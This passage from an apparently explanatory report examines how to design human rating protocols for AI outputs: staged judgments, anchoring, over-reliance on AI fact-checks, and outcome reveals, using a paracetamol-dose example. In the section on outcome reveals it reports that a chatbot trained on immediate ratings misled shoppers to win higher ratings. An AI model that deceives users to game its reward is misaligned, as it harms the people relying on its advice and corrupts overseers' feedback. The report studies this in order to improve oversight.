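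In one experiment, 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, suggested replacements and explained them. Some participants saw its suggestions straight away. Others worked under one of three forcing designs: they either decided first and could then update their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

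When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, participants who immediately saw its suggestion found the right one only 8% of the time, compared with 27% for those in a forcing design and 49% for those with no AI. Forcing also reduced how often participants followed the AI to the wrong ingredient, from 64% to 48%. So forcing helped, but people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Across all the meals, with good and bad suggestions together, forcing made almost no difference. Participants found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% of the time when they saw suggestions immediately.

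Agudo and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that judging first protects people from wrong advice. But its main results pool the judge-first design with the other two, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three. A delay may protect people as well as an initial judgment does. If so, a designer who wants only that protection could make raters wait for the fact-check without asking for an answer first. The raters would then have no recorded answer to defend.

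The benefit also varied between participants. On the strictest measure, which required both the right ingredient and the best replacement, forcing raised performance on the AI's errors from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking, and from 3% to 6% among the rest, an increase that could be due to chance. Participants found the forcing designs more complex than immediate suggestions, and they tended to do worse on the AI's errors with the systems they liked and trusted more. A designer who chooses the protocol raters prefer may therefore choose the one that protects them least from the AI's errors.

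### Keeping both judgments independent

If people revise their judgments badly, a designer can use a procedure that doesn't ask them to revise. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies one such procedure, called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI system each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without seeing either answer and breaks the tie.

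For the two paracetamol answers, a rater might choose X while an AI judge chooses Y. A second rater would then read both answers afresh, and the majority choice would win. Neither rater would see anyone else's choice or have to defend an earlier one.

The researchers calculated how the tree would have performed on ten existing datasets, rather than running it with live participants. The datasets contained over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and judging the truth of news headlines. For each case, the researchers took the AI's answer, formed every possible pair of people who had judged without advice, and counted how often the tree would have been right. They compared that rate with the accuracy of people who had received the AI's advice.

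The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and about 4.5 points overall. In at least three of the datasets, the advised participants made an initial judgment before they saw the AI's answer, so the comparison covers staged designs as well as advice-first ones.

A simple model shows where the gain comes from. Let p be the accuracy of a person alone and a the accuracy of the AI. Let H be the share of correct advice that people accept when it contradicts them, and F the share of incorrect advice that they accept. If everyone's errors are independent, then:

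Accuracy of the tree = pa + p(1 − a)p + (1 − p)ap

Accuracy with advice = pa + p(1 − a)(1 − F) + (1 − p)aH

In both formulas, the first term covers cases where the person and the AI are both right, the second covers cases where only the person is right, and the third covers cases where only the AI is right. The procedures differ only in whether a disagreement is settled by a new person, who is right with probability p, or by the original person, who has to decide whether to change their answer.

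People and the AI disagreed in about 34 of every 100 cases. The AI was right in about 21 of these and wrong in 13. People who received advice accepted it in 34% of the disagreements where the AI was right and kept their own correct answer in 80% of those where it was wrong, which gives about 7 + 10 = 17 correct answers. Tie-breakers agreed with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right and rejected its answer in 47% of those where it was wrong, which gives about 15 + 6 = 21 correct answers. The difference of four cases in 100 is close to the measured gain.

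Berger and colleagues interpret these rates with signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from their general tendency to say yes. The ability is d′ = z(H) − z(F), and the tendency is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A d′ of 0 means that a person cannot tell good advice from bad, and a positive c means that they tend to reject advice. The average rates above, H = 0.34 and F = 0.20, give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to take any.

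The tie-breakers sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% when it was wrong. The same calculation gives them a d′ of about 0.48 and a c of about −0.31. On these averages, they were hardly better at telling the AI's correct answers from its errors. They sided with it more often, which improved accuracy because the AI was right in most disagreements. When the AI was wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than people with advice.

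This also limits how much the tree can improve on the AI alone. Accepting the AI's answer in every disagreement would have produced 21 correct answers too. The tree's effect varied by task, which the averages don't show. It narrowed the gap on tasks where people with advice did worse than the AI alone, and extended their lead on tasks where they already did better.

The tree requires a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. For 1,000 items, that means 1,220 to 1,490 human judgments, each by someone reading the item from the beginning. A staged protocol collects 2,000 answers, but each of its 1,000 raters reads an item only once. The tie-breaker's skill also affects the tree's accuracy. Compared with giving people AI advice, pairing them with a tie-breaker from the top third of performers raised accuracy by 6 to 17 points, while pairing them with one from the bottom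 third lowered it by 1 to 3 points. An organisation could therefore save its experts for the contested items.

The tree also beat AI advice that came with an explanation in 11 of 16 comparisons and lost in three. All three losses were on a task where people had to spot fake hotel reviews. People working alone did barely better than chance on that task, so they added little as tie-breakers.

Applying the tree to ratings of model outputs raises two difficulties. First, a preference often has no right answer against which to measure a gain. Second, if the rater and the AI judge both wrongly prefer answer X because it is warm and well organised, they agree, and the tree accepts X without further review. The tree can catch only errors that the rater and judge do not share, but a fact-check could catch this one.

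### Removing the anchor or adding an opposite one

Designers can also deal with the anchor directly. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2025) compared two ways of doing so with 320 people in *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*. They studied an interview method analysts use to measure how much a person values different levels of something, such as rent. If rents range from €500 to €1,500, the analyst looks for the rent whose value to that person is halfway between the values of those two extremes. The analyst starts by suggesting a figure, such as €1,000, which can act as an anchor.

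The starting figure changed people's valuations, and therefore the overall scores of the options. The bias was smaller when the analyst avoided a starting point, and when the procedure included a counter-anchor, a second value that biases answers in the opposite direction. Participants did not judge model outputs or revise an answer after information was revealed, but their task resembled a preference rating in that it had no correct answer and depended only on their own values.

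In a rating task, removing the anchor means never showing raters the score or critique. This is easy and safe, but it gives up the judgment raters would make with that information. It also doesn't address anchors that raters bring with them, such as a remembered answer, which people often find more credible than a figure from someone else. The researchers mention warnings and rewards for accuracy as possible remedies for these anchors.

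Counter-anchoring keeps the information but balances it. A rater who is about to see a critique of X could also see one of Y, or see a high and a low previous rating together. Sun and colleagues warn that people may overcorrect if the opposing value is implausible, and that repeated counter-anchors make the task longer and more tiring. The method also suits scores and opinions better than fact-checks, because balancing a fact means inventing a false alternative. If the daily limit for paracetamol is eight tablets, for example, a counter-anchor of twelve would mislead the rater.

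### Checking AI labels or grading first

The question of order also arises when developers use people to oversee an AI judge. In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Dietz criticises both of the usual arrangements. In one, a person checks the AI judge's labels. Dietz objects that people anchor on these labels and tend to approve them, especially under time pressure. If developers then train the judge on those approvals, they train it on its own errors, which people have marked as correct.

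*Putting a human in the loop* gives some reason to doubt that people check algorithms well. Participants who monitored an algorithm's estimates of other people's performance were slightly less likely to change the estimates with the largest errors. They changed 60% of these, compared with 64% of the estimates with smaller errors.

However, Dietz overstates one piece of evidence. She cites Agudo and colleagues for the claim that people blindly agree with a wrong judge, and *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, a shorter piece with the same argument, says that they usually do. In Agudo's first experiment, only 15 of the 76 people who saw the wrong assessment first agreed with it, while many more ended up in the middle of the scale. The wrong advice harmed their judgment, but mostly not through blind agreement.

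In the other arrangement, people grade a set of outputs before they see any AI score, and developers tune the AI judge to match those grades. Dietz accepts that this removes the anchor, but objects that it leaves people without support in a hard task, because they have to sum up everything good or bad about a long answer in a single number. People get tired, overlook details, and change their standards along the way. An initial judgment in a staged protocol has the same weaknesses, so being free of anchoring does not make it a reliable measure of quality.

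In her own proposal, an expert reads some outputs, with the systems' names hidden and the order random, and notes the pieces of information that matter, called nuggets. The expert marks each nugget as something a good answer must have, should have or should avoid. A language model may tidy up the wording and then checks every output for each nugget, but it may not propose nuggets of its own. For the paracetamol question, "no more than eight 500 mg tablets in 24 hours" would be a must-have, and X would lose marks for leaving it out, even if its tone was pleasant.

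This applies the judge-first order to the criteria instead of the verdict. It also has a second stage, in which the expert can see which outputs a nugget would match, and how well, before settling on its wording. She may then be tempted to write what the model can easily find rather than what matters most. Dietz describes a prototype and reports no test with users, so it is not yet clear how often this would happen. The method also depends on the expert's knowledge. If she wrongly believes that the limit is twelve tablets, she will write the wrong nugget, and the model will apply her mistake to every answer.

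## What the reveal contains and how the follow-up is asked

In most of the experiments on order, people received a recommendation from an AI system. When designers reveal something else, a change of answer means something different. A rater may also change her answer because of how the second question is worded rather than because of what she learned.

### Four kinds of reveal

A reveal can contain evidence, a verdict, an outcome or a source. For the two paracetamol answers, these might be:

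| Reveal | What the rater of X and Y would see |
|---|---|
| Evidence | An extract from the leaflet supplied with the tablets, with the limit of eight in 24 hours |
| Verdict or critique | "Answer X is inaccurate", with or without reasons |
| Outcome | What happened to someone who followed X |
| Source | The name of the model that wrote each answer |

If a rater switches from X to Y after reading the leaflet, she has probably noticed for herself that X exceeds the limit and decided that this matters more than its warm tone. The switch is good evidence that she lacked a fact the first time. If she stays with X, the designer can't tell whether she overlooked the conflict or saw it and didn't mind.

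Showing the rater a verdict makes the conflict obvious, but it makes a change of answer harder to interpret. The rater may have understood why X is wrong, or she may simply trust the fact-checker, and her final judgment looks the same either way. A wrong verdict might have changed her answer just as easily. Adding reasons helps only if she can check them. Many of the Hanoi students switched from a correct answer to a wrong one after reading a full argument for it.

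Revealing the outcome lets the rater compare what happened with what she expected. This suits advice, which people mostly want for its consequences. But results also depend on luck and on what the person did with the advice.

The source doesn't change the text or add to what the rater knows about the dose. If she moves to Y because it came from a well-known model, she is relying on that model's reputation. As with the source labels discussed earlier, the change alone doesn't show whether she gave that reputation too much weight. A developer who wants to know which text is better should leave the names out, or show them only after the rater has given her final judgment on the facts.

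Some reveals add a consideration that was missing from the first question, such as the energy figures in the arenas described earlier. A user who then switches to the smaller model is accepting a possible loss of quality for lower energy use, rather than correcting a mistake.

It is best to reveal one kind of information at a time. If the rater sees the leaflet and the models' names together and then switches to Y, nobody can tell whether the leaflet or the names changed her mind.

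### Evidence against verdicts

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, contains the most detailed comparison of evidence and verdicts. Online raters judged whether single sentences from replies by Google's chatbot Gemini were factually accurate. Trained fact-checkers had already labelled all 1,918 sentences, so the team could score every rating as right or wrong.

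The help came from another AI system, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained to check facts. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotes, explained what they implied for each claim, and gave a verdict. The team ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. The system's confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with this verdict.

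Across all sentences, the system was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the system was right only 60.5% of the time, less often than people working alone. The main experiment concerns these difficult sentences, where raters have the most to contribute.

Jain and colleagues divided their raters into ten groups of about 72 people each. One group saw none of the system's output, and the other nine saw different parts of it, ranging from search results alone to everything the system had produced, including its confidence. One of these nine groups saw two complete outputs that argued for opposite verdicts, as in a debate. All raters could also search the web themselves.

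Only one kind of help clearly raised overall accuracy: search results with selected quotes, and no reasoning or verdict.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | System's verdict right | System's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(One figure caption in the paper gives 69.3% for raters without help, but 67.3% appears in the statistical analysis and fits the two columns on the right. The 45% is a calculation from the other numbers in its row.)

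Raters who saw verdicts did very well when the system was right and badly when it was wrong, and the losses cancelled most of the gains. The quotes helped when the system's verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. This may be because the system sometimes found good evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it, and raters who saw only the evidence could still draw the right one.

The team found significant over-reliance in three groups: raters who saw a verdict with quotes and reasoning, raters who saw all of that plus a confidence score, and raters who saw only a verdict and a confidence score. A verdict alone also lowered accuracy on the system's errors, but the drop could be due to chance. The debate format avoided over-reliance but didn't help when the system was right, perhaps because raters had twice as much text to read and ignored it.

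Warnings did not prevent over-reliance. The help appeared in a box marked as experimental, with a notice that it could mislead, and the tutorial included instructions to be critical of it. When Jain and colleagues offered to double the hourly pay of raters who got at least 80% right, accuracy barely changed in any of the three groups they tested.

The advantage of quotes is uncertain. It was the only significant improvement in nine comparisons with the unassisted group (p = 0.023), and one such result in nine can easily arise by chance. Among raters who could earn the bonus, the advantage shrank to 3.5 points and was no longer significant.

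Verdicts may also be better than quotes when the verdicts are reliable. Suppose the rates in the table hold generally and the system is right in a share q of cases. Raters who see its verdicts then score 86q + 45(1 − q), and raters who see only quotes score 79.3q + 64(1 − q). These are equal when q is about 0.74, so verdicts that are right more often than that would produce more accurate ratings than quotes alone. The true rates would differ on easier sentences, but Jain and colleagues found that some fuller forms of help beat quotes where the system was more confident. A pharmacist's verdict on the paracetamol limit should be right far more than 74% of the time, so showing it carries little risk, but quotes look safer for an AI system's critique of a difficult answer.

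The team then repeated the quotes condition with a wider pool of raters, including people from the earlier experiments. Using these raters' majority vote for the 280 difficult sentences and the system's verdict for the rest gave 91.3% accuracy over the whole set, compared with 89.3% for the same procedure with unassisted raters. But the unassisted ratings came from the first round of the research, when people had less practice, which may explain part of the difference.

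Practice mattered in the last round, which had about 470 people per group. Raters without help now averaged 82.7% on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1%. Quotes no longer improved accuracy on the difficult sentences, and showing the complete output, with verdicts and confidence, significantly reduced it. Experienced raters could presumably find the evidence themselves, and since more of their own answers were correct, wrong verdicts could mislead them more often. An organisation that employs the same raters for months should therefore retest its reveal, because a benefit found in a pilot with newcomers may later disappear.

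### Help that hides the AI's errors

A newer and larger study found a similar problem with two other kinds of help. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items. Some items asked about the behaviour of AI systems, such as whether a plan was safe to carry out, while others were ordinary questions about reasoning or culture. For each item, they took the most common answer among three raters as the human answer.

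In one condition, raters saw up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short rationale. The answers were in random order, with no sign of which one the model preferred. In the other condition, Gemini divided the item into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater. The rater could edit what Gemini had written and reviewed the final answer.

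| | No help | Three answers from Sonnet | Smaller questions from Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Items that Sonnet got wrong by itself | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Items that Gemini got wrong by itself | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed because raters with help did better on the items that the model got right, by 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 with Gemini, but corrected roughly two-fifths fewer of the models' errors. Judgments on those errors matter most when the purpose of human rating is to catch an AI system's mistakes. On a set of unsafe plans, for example, the share that raters judged correctly fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's answers and to 84.9% with Gemini's questions.

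Offering people several answers does not always protect them from a wrong one. On a dataset about deception by language models, when the answer Sonnet ranked first was wrong and another of its suggestions was right, only 11% of the raters who picked a listed answer chose the right one, which is worse than picking at random. These raters didn't know which answer Sonnet had ranked first, so they can't have been deferring to its ranking. The rationale for the wrong answer may have been more convincing, or raters may have chosen that answer for the same reasons that Sonnet ranked it first.

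Gemini's smaller questions gave raters less to do than the researchers had intended. Gemini had already filled in 96% of the culture items, so raters were mostly checking its work.

Shi and colleagues describe their results as observational comparisons, which cannot establish that the help caused the drop. Each kind of help also came from a different model, so the study cannot separate the effect of the format from that of the model.

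Both this study and the DeepMind one gave raters advice before they answered instead of using a staged protocol, so neither could measure how many correct answers the advice overturned. It is also unclear whether quotes would still be better than verdicts once a rater has committed to an answer. Answering first might make her less likely to accept a wrong verdict, but it might also make her less open to good evidence.

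Shi and colleagues suggest that future work test asking people for a judgment before showing them the advice. A proper test would collect initial judgments from three groups, then show quotes to one, quotes with a verdict to another, and nothing to a control group, before asking all three again. Some verdicts would have to be wrong, since over-reliance can't appear when the advice is always right.

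### Advice from several AI systems

A designer could reveal the verdicts of several AI judges at once, for instance "three out of three AI judges prefer Y". Tsuchiya and Baba studied this kind of reveal in a judge-advisor experiment that, unlike the two studies above, was staged. Their participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether people at a speed-dating event would want to meet again, rather than judging model outputs.

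In this part of the study, 260 people made 50 predictions each, with advice from one, three or five AI advisers. Each adviser was a small statistical model that was right in exactly 70% of cases, and GPT-4o turned its reasoning into a short explanation. Participants' initial answers were right 64% of the time on average.

Three advisers were better than one on two of the three tasks. Accuracy on incomes was 73.7% with three and 70.6% with one, and the medians for dating were 68% and 64%. Five advisers gave no significant advantage over one on any task.

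Agreement between the advisers had a much larger effect than their number. The table covers the trials with three advisers where the participant's initial answer differed from the advisers' majority:

| Task | Kept a correct answer, advisers unanimous | Kept a correct answer, advisers split 2–1 | Switched to correct advice, advisers unanimous | Switched to correct advice, advisers split 2–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
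| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

When all three advisers were wrong about someone's income, participants who had been right gave up their answer about four times out of five. Each participant saw few such cases, so the individual figures are rough, but the pattern is the same in all three tasks.

This is not all anchoring, because agreement is evidence. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and make their errors independently, a unanimous answer is right with probability

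0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 0.343 / 0.370 ≈ 93%

while the majority in a 2–1 split is right only 70% of the time. People ought to move further towards a unanimous panel. The difficulty is that these advisers were not independent. Tsuchiya and Baba had trained them on the same 500 cases, so they tended to share errors, and their agreement was worth less than the calculation implies. The same would be true of three AI judges that all prefer answer X because it is warm and well organised. A rater who sees "three out of three" has no way of knowing that, in effect, she is hearing one opinion three times.

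Social pressure may also have contributed. One participant wrote of the majority, "I felt I had to go along", which is compliance in the sense used earlier. But the survey support for this explanation is weak, because people who reported more pressure switched more often in only one of the nine combinations of task and panel size.

A single dissenter made participants less likely to adopt the majority's answer. With five advisers, participants who initially disagreed with a unanimous panel on the reoffending task switched to its answer 67% of the time, compared with 38% when one adviser dissented. On the dating task, the rate fell from 65% to 42%. When the advisers split three to two, participants became less confident and the advice no longer improved their accuracy on any task. A designer who reveals several verdicts should therefore include the dissenting ones, but can't expect a nearly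 even split to help raters much.

Another 88 people received advice from three human-like advisers with photographs, names and a conversational tone. Their accuracy and reliance on the advice did not differ detectably from those of people who saw plain AI advisers.

The experiment had no re-ask control, so not every switch shows the advisers' influence. The contrast between unanimous and split panels is more trustworthy because the same people faced both.

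### Learning the outcome

When someone rates advice straight away, part of the rating is a guess about what will happen if she follows it. The adviser can influence that guess. Liang and colleagues build their case for outcome reveals on this point, which they express as a difference between two expected values. In simplified form, with U(s) as the worth of an outcome s to the user:

Value before the outcome = sum over s of P(s, as the user believes after the conversation) × U(s)

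Value after the outcome = sum over s of P(s, from a source that the conversation didn't influence) × U(s)

Suppose a television with 8K resolution is worth 1 to a customer and one without it is worth −1. If the chatbot persuades her that a model is 90% likely to have 8K, the television's apparent value to her is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the real chance is 20%, its actual expected value is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Until she knows what she has bought, the chatbot can earn a better rating by making her even more certain, without improving the television.

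In the study with 200 people, ratings fell after the reveal for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, but not for the one trained with simulated outcomes. This difference is easier to interpret alongside the quality of the customers' shopping decisions, which Liang and colleagues also scored. A decision scored −1 if the product failed the customer's requirement, 0 if she bought nothing, and up to 1 if the product was suitable, with less for paying more than necessary. The average score was −0.16 for customers of the first chatbot and 0.43 for customers of the second. For the first chatbot, immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with these scores.

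The ratings of the first chatbot also became more spread out after the reveal, with the standard deviation rising from 0.94 to 1.55, as one would expect if some buyers found that it had misled them and others did not. The average alone would not show such a split, so a designer should look at how far each person's rating moved.

Buyers also had to decide whether to keep or return the product. The resulting regret rate was 64% for the first chatbot and 23% for the second. A question like this is useful alongside a second rating because the rater says what she would do instead of choosing a point on a scale. For the paracetamol answers, the equivalent would be "Which of these would you send to a friend who asked?"

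An outcome reveal can still leave out the alternatives that a user didn't choose, which the user needs to know about to judge the advice fairly. Liang and colleagues give an example from a chatbot that they had trained with limited information about outcomes. A simulated customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot told her that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. If she buys the $950 model and then learns only that it has adjustable racks, she has no reason to complain.

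Medical outcomes are less predictable than outcomes for products, where a television either has 8K resolution or it doesn't. Liver damage from too much paracetamol can take days to become apparent, so telling a rater that someone followed X and felt fine the next morning would mislead them. A rater may also give a single outcome more weight than the leaflet.

A designer also can't let people take twelve tablets to find out what happens, so the alternative is to describe a likely outcome. Liang and colleagues found in simulations that such descriptions need not be perfect. They trained one chatbot on outcomes predicted by a large model and another on outcomes predicted by the small model they were training. The chatbots scored 0.18 and 0.12 on average, compared with −0.71 for training on immediate ratings. With human raters, though, a predicted outcome works much like a verdict, because the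 rater has to trust whoever made the prediction and may rely on it too much.

### Wording the follow-up question

Each of the staged studies described here used one form of follow-up question, so none of them compared different wordings directly. Their designs still show where problems can arise.

The follow-up can ask "Do you want to change your answer?" or ask for a fresh rating. The first is quick, but it makes keeping the answer the default and implies that a change needs a reason. A rater who is tired or doesn't want to admit a mistake can say no. Others may take the question as a hint that they should change. These effects work in opposite directions, and the answers don't show which is stronger. A yes-or-no question also misses smaller changes, such as a move from "X much better" to "X slightly better".

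A fresh rating requires the same effort from everyone and records small changes in both directions. It also adds random variation, since people don't use a scale in exactly the same way twice, and this makes a re-ask control more important. Tsuchiya and Baba used fresh ratings and quizzed participants before the experiment on the rules, including that they could change their minds. Only participants who answered every question correctly could continue. Explaining this rule once at the start is better than repeating it after each reveal, where it can sound like a suggestion to change the rating.

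The second rating should use the same question as the first. Liang and colleagues describe their first rating as immediate satisfaction and their second as long-term satisfaction. Someone could enjoy a conversation, regret the purchase and give two different ratings without having changed her mind about anything. The labels on the scale need the same care. In the prompt for the simulated customers, 1 out of 5 meant, among other things, that the chatbot had given misleading or incorrect information. With that label, a customer who learns that the chatbot misled her almost has to give a low rating, which shows that she understood the reveal but not how much she minds.

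Designers also have to decide whether to display the initial judgment during the second stage. Displaying it means the rater doesn't have to remember it, and prevents accidental changes. It also makes the old answer the easiest to give, so it probably encourages self-anchoring. Hiding it has a limited effect when only a minute has passed, because most people will remember whether they chose X or Y. They are less likely to remember an exact score, or an answer from 30 items earlier. A reasonable compromise is to hide the initial judgment until the rater has submitted her final one, then show her both and ask her to explain any difference. She can't change either answer by then, so explaining the difference can't affect the ratings.

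Finally, the follow-up question should not favour one answer. Loaded words can bias it, and so can the choice of whom to ask. Arriaga and colleagues, for example, questioned only the users who had picked the larger model. Every rater should get the same follow-up, including those whose initial judgment agrees with the reveal.

For the paracetamol answers, a bad follow-up would be:

> Our experts found a dangerous error in X, the answer you chose. Would you like to change your answer to Y? (Yes / No)

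This wording gives the rater a verdict without the fact behind it, and the word "dangerous" signals how seriously to take it. It reminds her that she was wrong, which may make her defensive or eager to please. It offers a change in only one direction, makes no sense to someone who chose Y, and doesn't let her say that she still slightly prefers X.

A better version would be:

> From the leaflet supplied with 500 mg paracetamol tablets: "Adults: no more than 8 tablets in any 24 hours."
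>
> Which answer would be better for the person who asked?
>
> X much better / X slightly better / No difference / Y slightly better / Y much better
>
> How confident are you, from 1 to 7?

Here the rater has to apply the evidence herself, and both questions and the scale are the same as in the first stage. The phrase "for the person who asked" defines "better", which matters because X is arguably the better piece of writing.

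The weakness of this version is that she may not notice that X gives a different limit. The designer can check by asking how many tablets the leaflet allows and how many X allows. Asking before the final judgment ensures that she has seen the conflict, but also hints at the answer the designer expects. Asking afterwards can't influence her judgment, and it still identifies the raters who stayed with X only because they had missed the error.

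## The first answer as an anchor

A rater reads the follow-up after she has already recorded an answer. Self-anchoring may keep her closer to that answer than the evidence justifies, however well the designer words the follow-up.

People can anchor on a number they produced themselves. In the 1974 paper that described the wheel of fortune, Tversky and Kahneman also gave students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 512 for 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 and 2,250 for the same numbers in descending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students presumably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted that partial result too little.

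### Why a rater might stay put

Suppose a rater has chosen X, the warm answer with the wrong paracetamol limit, and then reads the leaflet. She may stay with X just because she has committed to it, since changing her answer would mean admitting she was wrong, even if nobody else will see it. If this is the cause, self-anchoring should be stronger when she put more effort into her first answer or felt surer of it.

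The wish to look consistent depends on believing that someone will see the answers. A paid rater may suspect that her employer compares her answers to find careless workers, and worry that reversing one within a minute will make her look careless. A promise that changes carry no penalty should weaken this pressure, and the pressure should disappear if she can't remember her first answer.

She may also interpret the new evidence to favour her first answer, for example by deciding that leaflets are overcautious or that X was describing what a doctor could allow. People find such reasons easily, and in experiments on choice blindness they even defend choices they never made. A promise of no penalty won't help, because she sincerely believes she has weighed the leaflet. A designer can check for this by asking raters how reliable the leaflet is. If those who first chose X trust it less than those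 who first chose Y, their first answers may have influenced how they read it, although a rater who clearly remembers a different limit has an honest reason to doubt it.

### When the latest information wins

The belief-adjustment model, a well-known theory of how people update their beliefs, starts from the same idea but predicts the opposite result. The psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published its full form in 1992. In this model, people who give an estimate after each piece of information anchor on their current position and adjust it according to how strongly the new piece supports or contradicts it (Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*). The model adds a contrast effect, which Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) summarise for financial decisions in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*. The higher a person's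 current belief, the more bad news lowers it and the less good news raises it.

Let S be the rater's opinion of X, from 0 (useless) to 1 (excellent), and let e be the size of a new piece of evidence, also from 0 to 1. Then:

After good news: new S = S + β × e × (1 − S)

After bad news: new S = S − α × e × S

Here β and α are the rater's sensitivities to good and bad news, and 1 means full sensitivity. Good news closes part of the distance to 1, and bad news closes part of the distance to 0, so a high opinion has little to gain and much to lose. With full sensitivity, a start of 0.5 and two pieces of evidence worth +0.5 and −0.5, the order matters a good deal:

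| Order | Start | After the first piece | After the second piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, then bad | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Bad, then good | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 |

The later piece of evidence has more effect in both orders. The gap of 0.25 between the two orders is the product of the two strengths, so it is the same wherever the rater starts. If both pieces point the same way, order makes no difference. For example, two favorable pieces with strengths of 0.5 and 0.2 move the rater from 0.5 to 0.8 whichever comes first.

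*Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) makes this last prediction for auditors, who revise their views as evidence comes in. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tests it directly. When the evidence conflicted, later pieces counted for more, and the effect was larger when the pieces were further apart in value, as the formula implies. The effect persisted even when the researchers trained the participants. None of these studies involved model outputs.

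In the paracetamol case, X's pleasant text is the good news and the fact-check is the bad news. A rater in a staged protocol reads the text first, so under the model she would finish at 0.375. If she learned of the error before reading the text, she would finish at 0.625. The model therefore predicts that staging makes raters harsher on X, whereas self-anchoring would make them more lenient.

The two ideas can be reconciled if a rater who has committed herself becomes less sensitive to what follows. If the second piece of evidence keeps only a fraction k of its force, the results in the table become 0.75 − 0.375k and 0.25 + 0.375k. These are equal when k is two thirds, so in this example commitment has to remove more than a third of the fact-check's force before the first impression outweighs it.

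The comparison with advice-first raters is less clear, because they give only one answer, at the end. Hogarth and Einhorn treated that case separately and expected the earliest evidence to count most when the series was short and simple. An advice-first rater sees the fact-check first, so she might be as harsh as the staged rater, or harsher. The model therefore does not firmly predict which group will end up further from X, but it is a good reason not to assume that self-anchoring will dominate.

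### Why a small revision proves little

Researchers who study advice-taking usually express revisions as the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a rater puts the chance that an answer is accurate at 70%, an adviser says 30%, and the rater then revises her estimate to 55%. Her weight of advice is (55 − 70) / (30 − 70) = −15 / −40 = 0.375. A weight of 0 means she ignored the adviser, and 1 means she adopted the adviser's figure.

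A weight below 0.5 looks like self-anchoring, but it may be exactly right. If her errors and the adviser's are independent, the most accurate mixture gives the advice a weight of

v(rater) / (v(rater) + v(adviser))

where v is the variance of each one's errors, a measure of how widely they scatter. Equal variances give 0.5. If the variance of her errors is 60% of the adviser's, the formula gives 0.6 / 1.6 = 0.375, which is the weight she used. To call her revision too small, a researcher would need to know how good she and the adviser are.

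An average weight also hides how individual raters responded. The average is the same whether 375 of 1,000 raters adopt the advice completely and the other 625 ignore it, or all 1,000 move three eighths of the way toward it. Random variation can also look like the effect of advice. If the same rater would have said 66% when asked again without advice, the formula assigns a weight of 0.1 to advice that had no effect. The formula is undefined when the advice equals the initial answer, since the denominator is then zero, and it can't be applied to a leaflet, which has no position on the rating scale.

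These problems also affect the evidence on experts. The radiologists in Fogliato's study seldom changed their answers to match the AI's. They may have anchored on their own first answers, but radiologists who distrusted the AI from the start would also have revised little. To separate these explanations, a researcher needs to compare them with similar people who have the same information but haven't already given an answer.

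### A test with four groups

A designer can make that comparison by assigning raters at random to four groups. The figures here are invented:

| Group | Procedure | Prefer X, first answer | Prefer X, second answer | Switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One judgment, without the fact-check | 70% | – | – |
| B | One judgment, with the fact-check from the start | 40% | – | – |
| C | Two judgments, nothing new in between (the re-ask control) | 70% | 69% | 12% |
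| D | Two judgments, with the fact-check in between (the staged protocol) | 70% | 52% | 30% |

The fact-check moves opinion by 30 points when raters see it from the start (A against B), but by 18 points when they have already answered (within D). The 12-point difference may be due to self-anchoring. Group C's preference for X fell by one point without any fact-check, so 17 points is a better estimate of the fact-check's effect in D.

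Each group had 200 raters. In C, 24 raters switched, 13 away from X and 11 towards it. In D, 60 switched, 48 away from X and 12 towards it. The fact-check led 35 more raters to move away from X, but it probably persuaded nobody that X was better, since about as many raters moved towards X in D as in C.

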